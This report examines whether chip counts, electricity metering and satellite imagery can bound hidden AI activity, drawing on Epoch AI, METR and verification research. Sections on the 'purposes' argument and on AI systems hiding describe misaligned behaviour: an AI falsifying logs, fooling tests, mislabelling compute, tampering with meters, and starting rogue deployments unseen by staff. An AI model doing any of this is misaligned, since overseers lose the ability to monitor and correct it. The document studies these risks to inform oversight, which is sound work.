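# Compute, energy and hardware accounting as a limit on hidden AI activity

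## The worry about hidden influence and the quantities that can be counted

Training or using a large AI model takes specialised processors (AI chips), such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. These chips sit in data centers, draw electricity and give off heat, and their use leaves records in the form of sales figures, shipping papers, building permits and utility bills. Physical accounting for AI combines such records with direct measurements to work out how much computing exists, where it is and who is using it. Much of the literature treats it as a way for governments to verify one another's compliance with agreements on AI development. It is also relevant to how much AI systems could do without the knowledge of the people responsible for them. Hidden AI activity here includes computation by AI systems, and physical work they direct, that overseers do not know about or that someone has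 misdescribed to them.

In 2020 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), drew a distinction between accessible and inaccessible information that captures the underlying worry. Information is accessible if people can check it themselves, or if the simplest model that predicts things they can check also supplies it. All other information is inaccessible. What Alice will say next is accessible because people can wait and hear it, but what she is thinking may not be. Christiano also contrasts the figure on a person's financial statement with the money that person really has. Anyone can read the statement, but the owner cares about who effectively controls the account and what would happen if they tried to spend from it, which are harder to establish.

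Christiano worries about AI systems that can plan using facts their overseers cannot check. He imagines a company that makes decisions entirely by metrics it can easily test. It would use up everything it could not measure, so its code would become unmaintainable, its customers' goodwill would run out and regulators would turn against it. An AI system trained to score well on checkable outcomes could likewise achieve visible gains by doing harm that nobody sees, such as taking on debts or leaking information. A system with some long-term goal of its own could build up influence while every outcome that people check looks good. Christiano calls this argument informal and thinks there is a reasonable chance that a solution lies in one of its gaps.

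One reply is that influence needs resources, resources are physical, and physical quantities must balance. An AI system with lasting influence on events has to run on chips somewhere. Those chips came from a factory and use electricity from a power plant. If the system acts on the physical world, it also needs machines, buildings and materials. An overseer who could never read the system's plans could still add up these quantities and look for what is missing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call chips the "fundamental substrate" of AI development and prefer tracking them through a narrow supply chain to relying on the detection of secret data centers. In Christiano's terms, the reply is that part of the real bank account is accessible. This accounting can track money, and influence won by persuasion, only through the equipment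 behind them.

### Energy, chips and computing time

Some quantities are better than others for exposing something missing from a total. Energy is the strictest case because it is always conserved. Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses energy, so energy is power multiplied by time. A data center that draws 100 megawatts for an average month of 730 hours uses 73,000 megawatt-hours. All of that energy has to go somewhere, and nearly all the electrical energy that computing equipment consumes turns into heat, according to the American energy-efficiency group ACEEE. An overseer could therefore, in principle, measure the same flow twice, as electricity coming in and as heat going out.

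An energy total gives much weaker evidence about what the machines were doing. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that an idle Nvidia H100 draws 72.5 watts, against a maximum of 700. Power draw is therefore a fair hint of whether a chip is busy, but it does not show that the chip is doing anything useful. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta runs dummy calculations on its chips during training, drawing up to about 800 watts per chip, to keep the load on the electrical system steady.

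An auditor with access can count chips, because each one is a discrete object with a definite location until someone scraps it. The total is not conserved, however, since factories make chips and recyclers shred them. The documentation for *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimated sales kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, says that AI hardware generally lasts for several years, though the exact lifetime is disputed. The database does not subtract retired chips. Epoch AI expects this to matter little while the stock grows so quickly, since most existing chips are recent. A strict balance would still need to record scrapped chips, and falsifying that record is an obvious way to hide working ones.

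Computing time is the hardest of these quantities to account for. Zhu (2026) points out in *Spot Markets for AI Inference* that an unused hour of a chip's time cannot be stored or recovered later. The upper limit is easy to calculate, since a thousand chips offer 24,000 chip-hours a day. However, no physical law preserves a record of how many of those hours were used, so an auditor who counts the chips the next morning cannot tell from the count whether they ran overnight.

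Idle hours are also normal. Training a model can keep a cluster busy around the clock for months, but inference, which is running the finished model for users, follows their working day. Zhu reports that on one public inference marketplace, the busiest hour of the day carries 2.6 times the traffic of the quietest. A fleet just large enough for that peak would use 69 percent of its capacity on average. Unauthorised work could run in the remaining 31 percent without any extra chips, although it would add to the electricity bill.

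Overseers have to infer computing time from something physical, such as power, or rely on logs. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe the chip-hour as a coarse unit, but note that it is the industry's standard billing metric and has several physical correlates that an electricity meter or a camera could detect. It is also becoming a financial commodity. In May 2026, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), the exchange operator CME Group and its partner Silicon Data announced futures contracts of 730 units each, where a unit is one H100 running for one hour.

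Scher and Thiergart describe a possible audit in chip-hours. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips have done, and a verifier confirms as many entries as possible, for instance by re-running some of the declared work. The operator then has to show that too few unverified hours remain for a violation. The weak point is confirming how many hours the work took. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might condense a job into fewer chip-hours while preserving the physical signature that the verifier expects, which would free the remaining hours for other work.

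### The balance as an equation

For anything that people can hold in stock, the account takes the following form:

B = S₀ + I − O − S₁ = U + ε

S₀ is the opening stock, I the recorded inflows, O the recorded outflows and S₁ the stock measured at the end of the period. If the books are complete and every measurement is exact, the balance B is zero. Otherwise B is the sum of U, the net amount that left without a record, and ε, the combined measurement error, and the auditor sees only that sum. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For*, a glossary entry on nuclear safeguards, uses the same arithmetic and separates countable items from bulk material. For items, the balance should be zero, and any other value requires an investigation, even if the cause turns out to be an accounting mistake. For bulk material, a nonzero balance is expected because no scale or flow meter is exact.

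A hypothetical data center shows the difference. It starts the year with 80,000 chips, receives 30,000, and scraps or ships out 9,000, so it should have 101,000 at the end. The final count is 100,200, which leaves 800 chips unaccounted for. Because chips are counted as whole items, ordinary measurement error does not explain the gap. Someone can investigate whether the count missed a room, somebody forgot to log a pallet of failed hardware, or the 800 chips are running somewhere else.

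The auditor can also check one month of the same site's electricity. The site stores almost no energy outside its batteries, so the balance is what came in minus what the known loads used. The main meter records 73,000 megawatt-hours and the known loads add up to 72,600, which leaves 400. If each total has an independent standard error of 0.5 percent, or about 365 megawatt-hours, the standard error of the difference is √(365² + 363²), or roughly 515. Error alone could easily produce a remainder of 400, so the auditor has no grounds for an accusation but also can't rule out a real hidden load of that size.

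Real instruments often have errors that lean in one direction. Ardestani and colleagues found that the sensors in Meta's server racks consistently overstate power, and had to correct them against more accurate sensors further up the supply. Averaging repeated readings does not remove such a bias. A deliberately falsified reading would enter the total just as easily.

The equation also cannot detect chips that arrive without a record and are left out of the closing count, because they change neither side of the account and the balance remains zero. Better instruments would not fix this. A site's own books can reveal only the loss of chips that were once recorded, so an auditor looking for unrecorded chips has to extend the accounting beyond the site, starting from the factories.

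### One kilowatt per H100

Different chips are usually added up in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. To convert a chip, Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second by the H100's figure of 1.979 × 10¹⁵. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it is based on chips' specifications, and their performance in use can differ.

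Published figures for the power an H100 needs differ mostly in how much they count beyond the chip itself. The chip is rated at 700 watts. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) adds about 575 watts per chip for the other components in the same server, and roughly 10 percent more for storage, networking and the rest of the cluster. Cooling and electrical losses add to this, and engineers express them as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a facility's total power to the power of its computing equipment. In the methodology for its data center database, Epoch AI reports an average PUE of 1.09 for Google in 2025, and assumes 1.2 to 1.4 at peak load, when hot weather makes cooling harder.

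Manufacturers' ratings also exceed what the machines draw. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, ran training jobs on an eight-H100 server rated at 10.2 kilowatts and measured a maximum draw of 8.4 kilowatts. Average draw is lower still, and Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, use 7.3 kilowatts for such a server. They size the facility's power supply for peak draw and hot weather, however, with a margin for contingencies.

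| Kilowatts per H100 | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | Share of an eight-chip server, average during training | Newkirk and colleagues |
| 1.05 | Share of the server, highest measured draw | Latif and colleagues |
| 1.28 | Share of the server, manufacturer's rating | Latif and colleagues |
| 1.31 | Design load of a 100,000-chip facility | Newkirk and colleagues |
| 1.39 | Power budget of a 150-megawatt Meta data center, had it held H100s | Ardestani and colleagues |
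| 1.5 | Computing equipment of a 100,000-chip cluster, rounded up | Patel and Nishball |

A few estimates fall outside even this range. Patel and Nishball estimate that their cluster uses 1.59 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. That averages about 1.8 kilowatts per chip, which is outside the range presumably because it includes cooling.

The working conversion is about 1 kilowatt of facility power per H100-equivalent. This is close to the average draw per chip at an efficient H100 site. The chip's share of its server's power is 0.91 kilowatts, and multiplying that by Google's power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.09 gives 0.99 kilowatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the same round number, equating a 10-megawatt facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

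The estimate of one kilowatt per H100 is less accurate for a site's rated capacity, and the direction of the error depends on the age of the hardware. Ardestani and colleagues calculate that Meta's 150 megawatts would have held about 108,000 H100s, not 150,000. Meta installed some 83,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips instead, each of which it rates at 2.4 H100s for training. That makes about 199,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 0.75 kilowatts each, and power per unit of computing continues to fall.

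By that conversion, the invented site's unexplained 400 megawatt-hours, an average of 0.55 megawatts over the month, could power about 550 H100s in a facility that holds 100,000. An auditor might begin to take the unexplained energy seriously if it reached twice the standard error, which would be enough to power about 1,400 H100s.

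## Three views of what physical accounts can show

Researchers who study the monitoring of AI hardware agree that computing leaves physical records, but they disagree about how much those records can rule out. Some think the records put a meaningful limit on hidden AI activity. Others agree that there is a limit but think it is too high, because a small or scattered project could stay under it and still do serious damage. A third view is that limiting the amount of computing does not limit what it is used for, so an AI system could do harm with chips and electricity that are all correctly recorded.

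Much of the debate assumes the same division of labour. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt to the development of AI substantially smarter than people. To check compliance, governments would find the AI chips that already exist, track new ones as factories produce them, and monitor what the known chips are doing. In the balance equation, the existing chips are the opening stock and the new ones are the inflows. Monitoring the known chips covers how they are used, which the equation leaves out.

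Koopmanschap and Barten use the same division and point out that success at one task makes another easier. If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, investigators have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, because the number of hidden chips cannot grow after that.

### The accounts as a ceiling

The argument for a ceiling grew out of proposals to govern AI through its hardware, notably Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by Girish Sastry and colleagues. It runs as follows:

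1. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but a chip is a physical object that several people cannot use at once, as *On the compute governance era and what has to come after* puts it.
2. Very few firms can make these chips, or the memory and machinery that their production requires, so inspectors can count them at the source.
3. Large numbers of chips need a building, a power supply and cooling equipment, and outsiders can look for all of these.
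4. A hidden project would have to escape the chip count, the electricity records, the search for buildings and the notice of everyone who might report it, all at the same time.
5. Hidden AI activity therefore cannot be larger than what slips past all of these checks together.

The claim about supply is the best supported. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a concentrated supply chain in mid-2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips use. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Scher and Thiergart put the number of fabrication plants necessary for AI chips at fewer than 20. An auditor could also check the stages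 against one another, for example by asking why a factory had shipped more memory than the recorded processors could use.

Koopmanschap and Barten think it is technically sufficient to track every new chip from fabrication to installation and to stop production at any plant that inspectors cannot track. In the worst case, governments could halt production altogether. They also think nobody could now build a secret factory for frontier chips, because the plant would be too large and complex. These arguments apply to chips not yet made. A count of the millions already sold is only as accurate as the sales and ownership records, which do not identify the owners of a substantial number of chips.

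The claim that a project must escape every check at once depends on how independent the checks are. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues set out six "largely independent" layers. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use external devices that record network traffic or physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. If six fully independent checks each had an even chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. That chance would be much higher if one forged record or corrupt official could defeat several checks. Baker and colleagues also expect violators to be able to get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research on them makes substantial progress.

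The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would set low limits on compute. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those above 10²², and forbid keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running 8-bit operations at half their peak speed, they would take about a week to reach the approval threshold and two years to reach the banned level.

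Chips also attract attention because the alternatives are poor. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify. It notes that current techniques cannot reliably verify the inner workings of AI models for outside parties.

### What an agent can keep from its principal

Economics offers a separate reason to expect a limit. In economics, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. The principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does, so the agent can sometimes gain more than the job would otherwise pay. Economists call this surplus an agency rent.

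In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson uses the idea of agency rents to answer Christiano's worry about AI systems that seek influence. Hanson finds it plausible that these rents grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so people who delegate twice as much would lose about twice as much and still gain overall. As Hanson reads it, Christiano's scenario requires losses to grow so much faster than gains that people end up far worse off than before. Hanson knows of no support for this in the academic literature on agency. Economic models usually treat agents as perfectly rational, and therefore as intelligent as any agent could be, yet the rents they predict are typically modest. He compares humanity to a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom, and doubts that the child would do worse if the candidates were more capable.

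Hanson's argument combines naturally with physical accounting, though he does not discuss meters or chip counts. An AI system's hidden influence depends on what it can withhold from its principal. Nobody can store chip-hours, so a system that diverted them would have to turn them into something that lasts. Extra chips or machines would belong in a physical account, and money in a financial one. A stored copy of a model needs only disk space and would be much harder to notice.

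Suppose an AI system handles resources worth Y each year and keeps a fraction f of them. After T years it has gained f × Y × T, before any return on what it invests. One percent of a fleet of 100,000 chips, for instance, is the full-time use of 1,000 chips. Closer metering lowers the largest f that could go unnoticed, but Y rises as people delegate more to the system.

Some of the conditions that keep agency rents modest may not hold for AI. Hanson himself lists factors that make agency harder, including actions hidden from both principals and other agents, noisy information about outcomes, and agents who can easily coordinate. Copies of a single AI model might coordinate far more easily than human employees do. Economists also tend to assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so their models cannot show that a principal is safe from an unforeseen action, such as an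 AI system altering the readings of the meter that monitors it.

Christiano's worry also applies when rents are not unusually large. Very many AI systems collecting ordinary gains over a long period could end up with more influence than people, even if everyone became richer. Hanson acknowledges a related possibility, that AI systems paid for their work could save and eventually control most capital. They could do that openly, so searching for missing resources would not prevent it.

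### A ceiling that is too high

Scher and Thiergart give several reasons to doubt that physical searches would find every project that matters. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds evidence about how little computing some AI research needs. Together they support this argument:

1. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year as algorithms improve.
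2. Some important work needs very little computing to begin with.
3. Developers can spread a large job over many small sites.
4. A small site looks much like any other commercial building and draws no more power than many of them.
5. Accurate accounts can therefore leave enough room for a dangerous project.

The first premise rests on an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Scher and Thiergart use that estimate to calculate that a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. They also cite an estimate that the computation chips perform per watt grows about 1.6 times each year. If the two trends multiply, the power needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of 4.8 a year, and a project that needed 100 megawatts would need only 10 after about a year and a half. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite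 detection at roughly 10 megawatts, so a ceiling that was adequate when governments signed an agreement could soon be too high.

Some AI research already needs very little hardware. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Researchers had developed around half of these innovations with less than eight H100-equivalents, which is about one server. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

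Developers can split larger jobs across several sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers. Each site would hold 5,000 chips and draw about 6 megawatts, similar to the power used by 5,500 American homes. Even if this cost 30 percent more than a single site, a government determined to break an agreement could afford it. Google had already trained versions of its Gemini model across several data centers, but these had fast connections between them that a covert network might lack.

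This difficulty is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, though their doubts about the search don't extend to accounting in general. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate, whereas more than 80 percent of data-center power in 2024 went to non-AI work. Inspecting every medium or large data center would waste effort and could expose sensitive government systems.

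A count that starts at the factory still needs a reliable figure for the chips already in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as the relevant quantity shrinks. They cannot rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

Parts of this argument have good replies. Scher notes that many ideas that do well in small experiments work poorly at scale, and that some of the most consequential innovations have different benefits in large training runs. To confirm such ideas, researchers would need more chips, which would make them easier to detect. Scher and Thiergart add that efficiency gains, if they spread, help whoever has the most computing, so large declared projects may stay ahead of small hidden ones. Harack, Trager and colleagues,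 in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume that training across many sites loses little efficiency and that algorithms may improve rapidly. They still expect governments to be able to verify rules for data centers after a few years of serious preparation.

These replies are more reassuring about a secret project overtaking the leading developers than about an AI system keeping a few copies of itself running unnoticed. Such copies would not need to outperform other systems to persist.

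### Purposes that quantities do not reveal

The remaining argument allows that the accounts may be complete and exact. Much of it comes from a talk by Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, about a future in which AI systems do most important work and some of them pursue goals that people did not intend:

1. Physical accounts record how much of something exists, where it is and who owns it. The same quantities can serve very different ends.
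2. People give AI systems real resources to do real work, and will give them more.
3. As the work becomes harder for people to understand, they will judge AI systems by measured results and rely on other AI systems to monitor them.
4. An AI system could then pursue its own ends within its assigned work, describe the work falsely or alter the records.
5. Every balance could come to zero while hidden AI activity continued.

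Suppose that the auditor of the hypothetical data center in the previous section finds every chip and matches every megawatt-hour to a known load. An AI agent that schedules the site's jobs might still have labelled the work of 2,000 chips as software testing when they were running something else. The chip and energy accounts would still balance, because the chips are where they should be and the electricity went to the machines on the list.

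Christiano imagines AI systems that design and run factories, warehouses and data centers, write most code and make most trades. They also do most of the monitoring, because events move too quickly for people to follow. He does not think this is necessarily bad, and his hopeful scenarios also have good AI systems keeping bad ones in check. His concern is that training an AI system to score well may teach it to corrupt the scoring. His examples range from flattering the evaluator, to writing code that fools a test or creating false logs, to tampering with a server so that investigators cannot see what happened. When people catch and penalise such behaviour, the system might learn to stop misbehaving or to misbehave only where nobody will notice. Christiano does not know which to expect.

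How much this matters depends on how much work AI systems have taken over. In February 2023, Christiano thought people would probably be all right even if every system trained with deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, turned against them at once. He expected this to become less true as more capable systems spread. His scenario also requires many systems to fail together, including those doing the monitoring.

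AI developers already study harm that could occur during the ordinary use of their models. The AI company Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage from internal and external use of its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be "very low but not negligible", according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system that committed sabotage during its assigned work would be using computing time that the company had provided for that work.

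The usual answer is to monitor what known chips are doing. Baker and colleagues would have verifiers confirm which models, data and code ran, and then test them. That could expose the 2,000 mislabelled chips. It would be less effective against a model that ran as declared but planted a flaw in software it was asked to write, unless the tests happened to trigger the same behaviour. Identifying customers has a similar limitation. An article in Lawfare suggests that know-your-customer rules for cloud computing companies could help governments spot problematic developments in AI, but an AI agent using its employer's account would pass such a check because the customer is genuine.

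### When the party in hiding is an AI system

The verification literature is mostly about states and companies. Scher and Thiergart plan for well-resourced governments and suggest reading their work as an answer to how the United States and China could check on each other. Baker and colleagues want methods that work even against states determined to conceal a violation. Scher names three kinds of potential violator: covert state projects, established AI developers, and rogue academics or other researchers with fewer resources. Using this work to judge what an AI system could hide from its own developer, or from everyone, extends it beyond its main subject.

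Concealment is in some respects harder for an AI system than for a state. A state can start with territory, power stations, secrecy laws and sometimes its own chip factories. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts. An AI system starts with none of these assets, so to run independently of its developer, it would have to buy, rent or steal the use of chips, keep them working and avoid the people trying to shut it down. The data center's owner would normally want to find it, too. Inspectors who check on a foreign government must negotiate for access to meters and buildings, but a company can examine its own.

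In other respects, concealment becomes easier. An AI system may already be running inside a large data center and not need to build anything. Scher notes that AI systems are trivially easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. Two of Baker and colleagues' six layers, whistleblowers and staff interviews, depend on somebody knowing about the violation, so they would reveal nothing if an AI system hid its activity from every employee.

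Hanson applies the economics of delegation directly to AI, but without physical accounts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) addresses the more practical question of whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information about how the companies used and monitored them. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them.

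That result is consistent with a limit on hidden activity that still allows some. METR reached it by considering what the agents could do, whether they might try and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them, not by accounting for chips or electricity. The assessment also covers a single month in early 2026, and METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially over the following months.

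### The questions that divide the views

Someone could accept parts of all three arguments. Much of the disagreement turns on four questions that evidence can at least partly answer:

- How large is the unrecorded remainder? If investigators could match nearly every AI chip to an owner and a place, the argument for a ceiling would be strong. A remainder of a million chips would leave room for large hidden projects, although missing paperwork could explain much of it.
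- How finely can anyone measure it? National electricity statistics might miss a site that a meter on the building would reveal, and the building's meter might miss a small job on a few of its chips. The answer for a metered data center is its hidden-compute bound, the largest amount of undeclared computation that the measurements cannot rule out.
- What could an AI system accomplish with the remainder? A thousand chips might be far too few to train a leading model and more than enough to run copies of an existing one. Those who think the ceiling is too high need to show that the amount beneath it is dangerous, and those who find it reassuring need to show the opposite.
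- Who takes the measurements and keeps the records? A tight limit is worth little if the party it constrains can change the readings. Better instruments help only if people can trust the whole path from the sensor to the published total, and that becomes harder when AI systems operate much of it.

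## How much AI hardware is unaccounted for

Outside researchers can estimate how many AI chips manufacturers have sold, how many have a known owner and how many have a known location. Koopmanschap and Barten compare these totals using Epoch AI's figures. Of 20.2 million chips produced, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and had identified the facilities that house about 15 percent. The other 4.5 million consist of 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to China and 3.36 million with other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

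Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Each newer chip counts as more than one H100-equivalent. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, which together have the capacity of 2 million H100s. A million missing H100-equivalents could therefore be a million H100s or only 400,000 of those TPUs.

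The total has also grown since then. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 12 million H100-equivalents had been sold by mid-2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of all chips sold grew by a factor of 2.6 over the following year. That would bring the total to about 31 million by mid-2026.

### Sales and owners

Nobody has counted these chips individually, so Epoch AI estimates how many have been sold. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the company's reported revenue, which included $102.3 billion from computing products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI divides each quarter's revenue among chip models, using Nvidia's remarks to investors, and converts the result into chips using estimated prices. Epoch AI notes that most of the resulting 90 percent intervals extend from the central estimate by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.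 The database covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), so the total leaves out chips from smaller firms.

Epoch AI uses company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports to estimate how this total is divided among large buyers. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Chinese companies own just over 5 percent. Nobody has checked these estimates by matching serial numbers to server racks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers who owns the chips, not who uses them, and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use.

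A remainder of one million is small compared with the uncertainty in these estimates. Epoch AI's interval for Google's TPUs alone runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Mistakes can be just as large as the remainder. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) recorded that the researchers had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category of owners, which had added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent, to the world total. Koopmanschap and Barten's million is therefore a rough measure of what remains unexplained and should not be read as a count of hidden chips.

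### Known locations

Locations are harder to establish than owners, but Epoch AI has made rapid progress. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), published when Epoch AI launched its database of large data centers in November 2025, reported 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the computing capacity delivered worldwide. The database has since grown to 96 sites, whose computing equipment can draw a combined 15.1 gigawatts. On December 3, 2026, the database's *Methodology* put its coverage at 46 percent of deployed capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval implies that between 21 and 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity is at sites outside the database.

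Most of the missing capacity is probably at sites that Epoch AI has not looked for. Its researchers prioritize the largest data centers, focus mostly on the United States and, with some exceptions, leave out sites that opened before 2024. They learn of new data centers from company announcements, news stories, other databases and social media, and sometimes find them by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while searching for a Meta data center in Ohio. Epoch AI acknowledges that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing capacity.

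The ownership figures support this explanation. If Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million H100-equivalents to owners and located only 15 percent of 20.2 million, then at least 12.7 million belonged to a known company but had no known address. Google and Microsoft presumably know where their own chips are. The share of capacity with a known location also tripled in a year when total capacity roughly doubled, as one would expect if effort were the main constraint. Still, unsearched places provide no evidence either way and could include a hidden site.

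Customs records offer a coarser way to locate chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page describes an analysis of these records that put 72 percent of the AI computing capacity produced since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. Such figures can show that a country has more chips than expected, but not which buildings hold them.

### From a satellite image to a number of chips

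Epoch AI usually begins its search for a data center with an approximate location. After its researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found a large patch and recognised the design of the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. An AI data center usually has rows of cooling units around it or on its roof, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. A warehouse may be as large, but it has loading bays and trucks along its edges instead.

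Permits provide some of the information missing from the images. Operators normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists the number of generators and how much power each can supply. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although this is becoming less reliable at the largest sites. Applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Many governments do not publish these documents online, which is one reason coverage is thinner outside the United States.

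The next step is to estimate power from the cooling equipment. In images where each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, researchers can count the fans on each cooling unit and measure their diameter. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and uses it to estimate how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. The calculation is then:

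computing power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

Here computing power means the electrical power the site's computing equipment can draw. The overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

To convert power into chips, Epoch AI divides it by the power that one chip needs, including its share of the server and the network:

number of chips = computing power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × network and other overhead)

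This requires knowing which chips are inside, which satellite images can't show. Unless a company has disclosed the chip model, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft building running by the second quarter of 2025 contains Nvidia B200s.

That assumption greatly affects the result. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a page on a Google site in Nebraska, gives each of three finished buildings 79 megawatts of computing power. It counts the first, opened in 2024, as about 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third, opened in 2026, as about 111,000. The whole difference comes from the newer chips that Epoch AI believes Google installed. The page also infers opening dates from the state of construction, so it would count a finished building as full even if its chips had not yet been installed.

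### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI calculates that 80 percent of its estimates of computing power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For a site estimated at 100 megawatts, that means a range of about 71 to 140 megawatts. The cooling model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference figures the researchers had for comparison, such as those based on a known number of chips. But the researchers had adjusted the model to fit these same cases after larger initial errors, so it may be less accurate for unfamiliar designs.

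One of the best checks on the model comes from Omaha, where Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, the model estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to 211.7 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion of 4,396 watts of heat for every 3 gallons per minute. The two figures differ by less than 1 percent. However, the permit confirms only how much heat the towers could remove, and Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power in each building is little more than a third of that.

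The method failed at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They recognised that this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and corrected the model after learning what the equipment was. A misidentification that produced a believable number would be harder to notice, so Epoch AI looks for several sources on each site. For the OpenAI data center in Abilene, Texas, it has six estimates of the power of each building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147.

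Other researchers have been more sceptical. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The report accepts that satellites cannot see hardware indoors, but defends them as an independent check on construction and a source of broad capacity estimates. It found that company announcements about sites in Tennessee and the United Arab Emirates did not always match the images. It deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no distinctive features.

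### Detection by size

The best available evidence on smaller sites comes from an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. The four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and one was a small university cluster. A single study with so few small sites cannot establish exactly where detection begins to fail, as Koopmanschap and Barten also note. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities than public research can.

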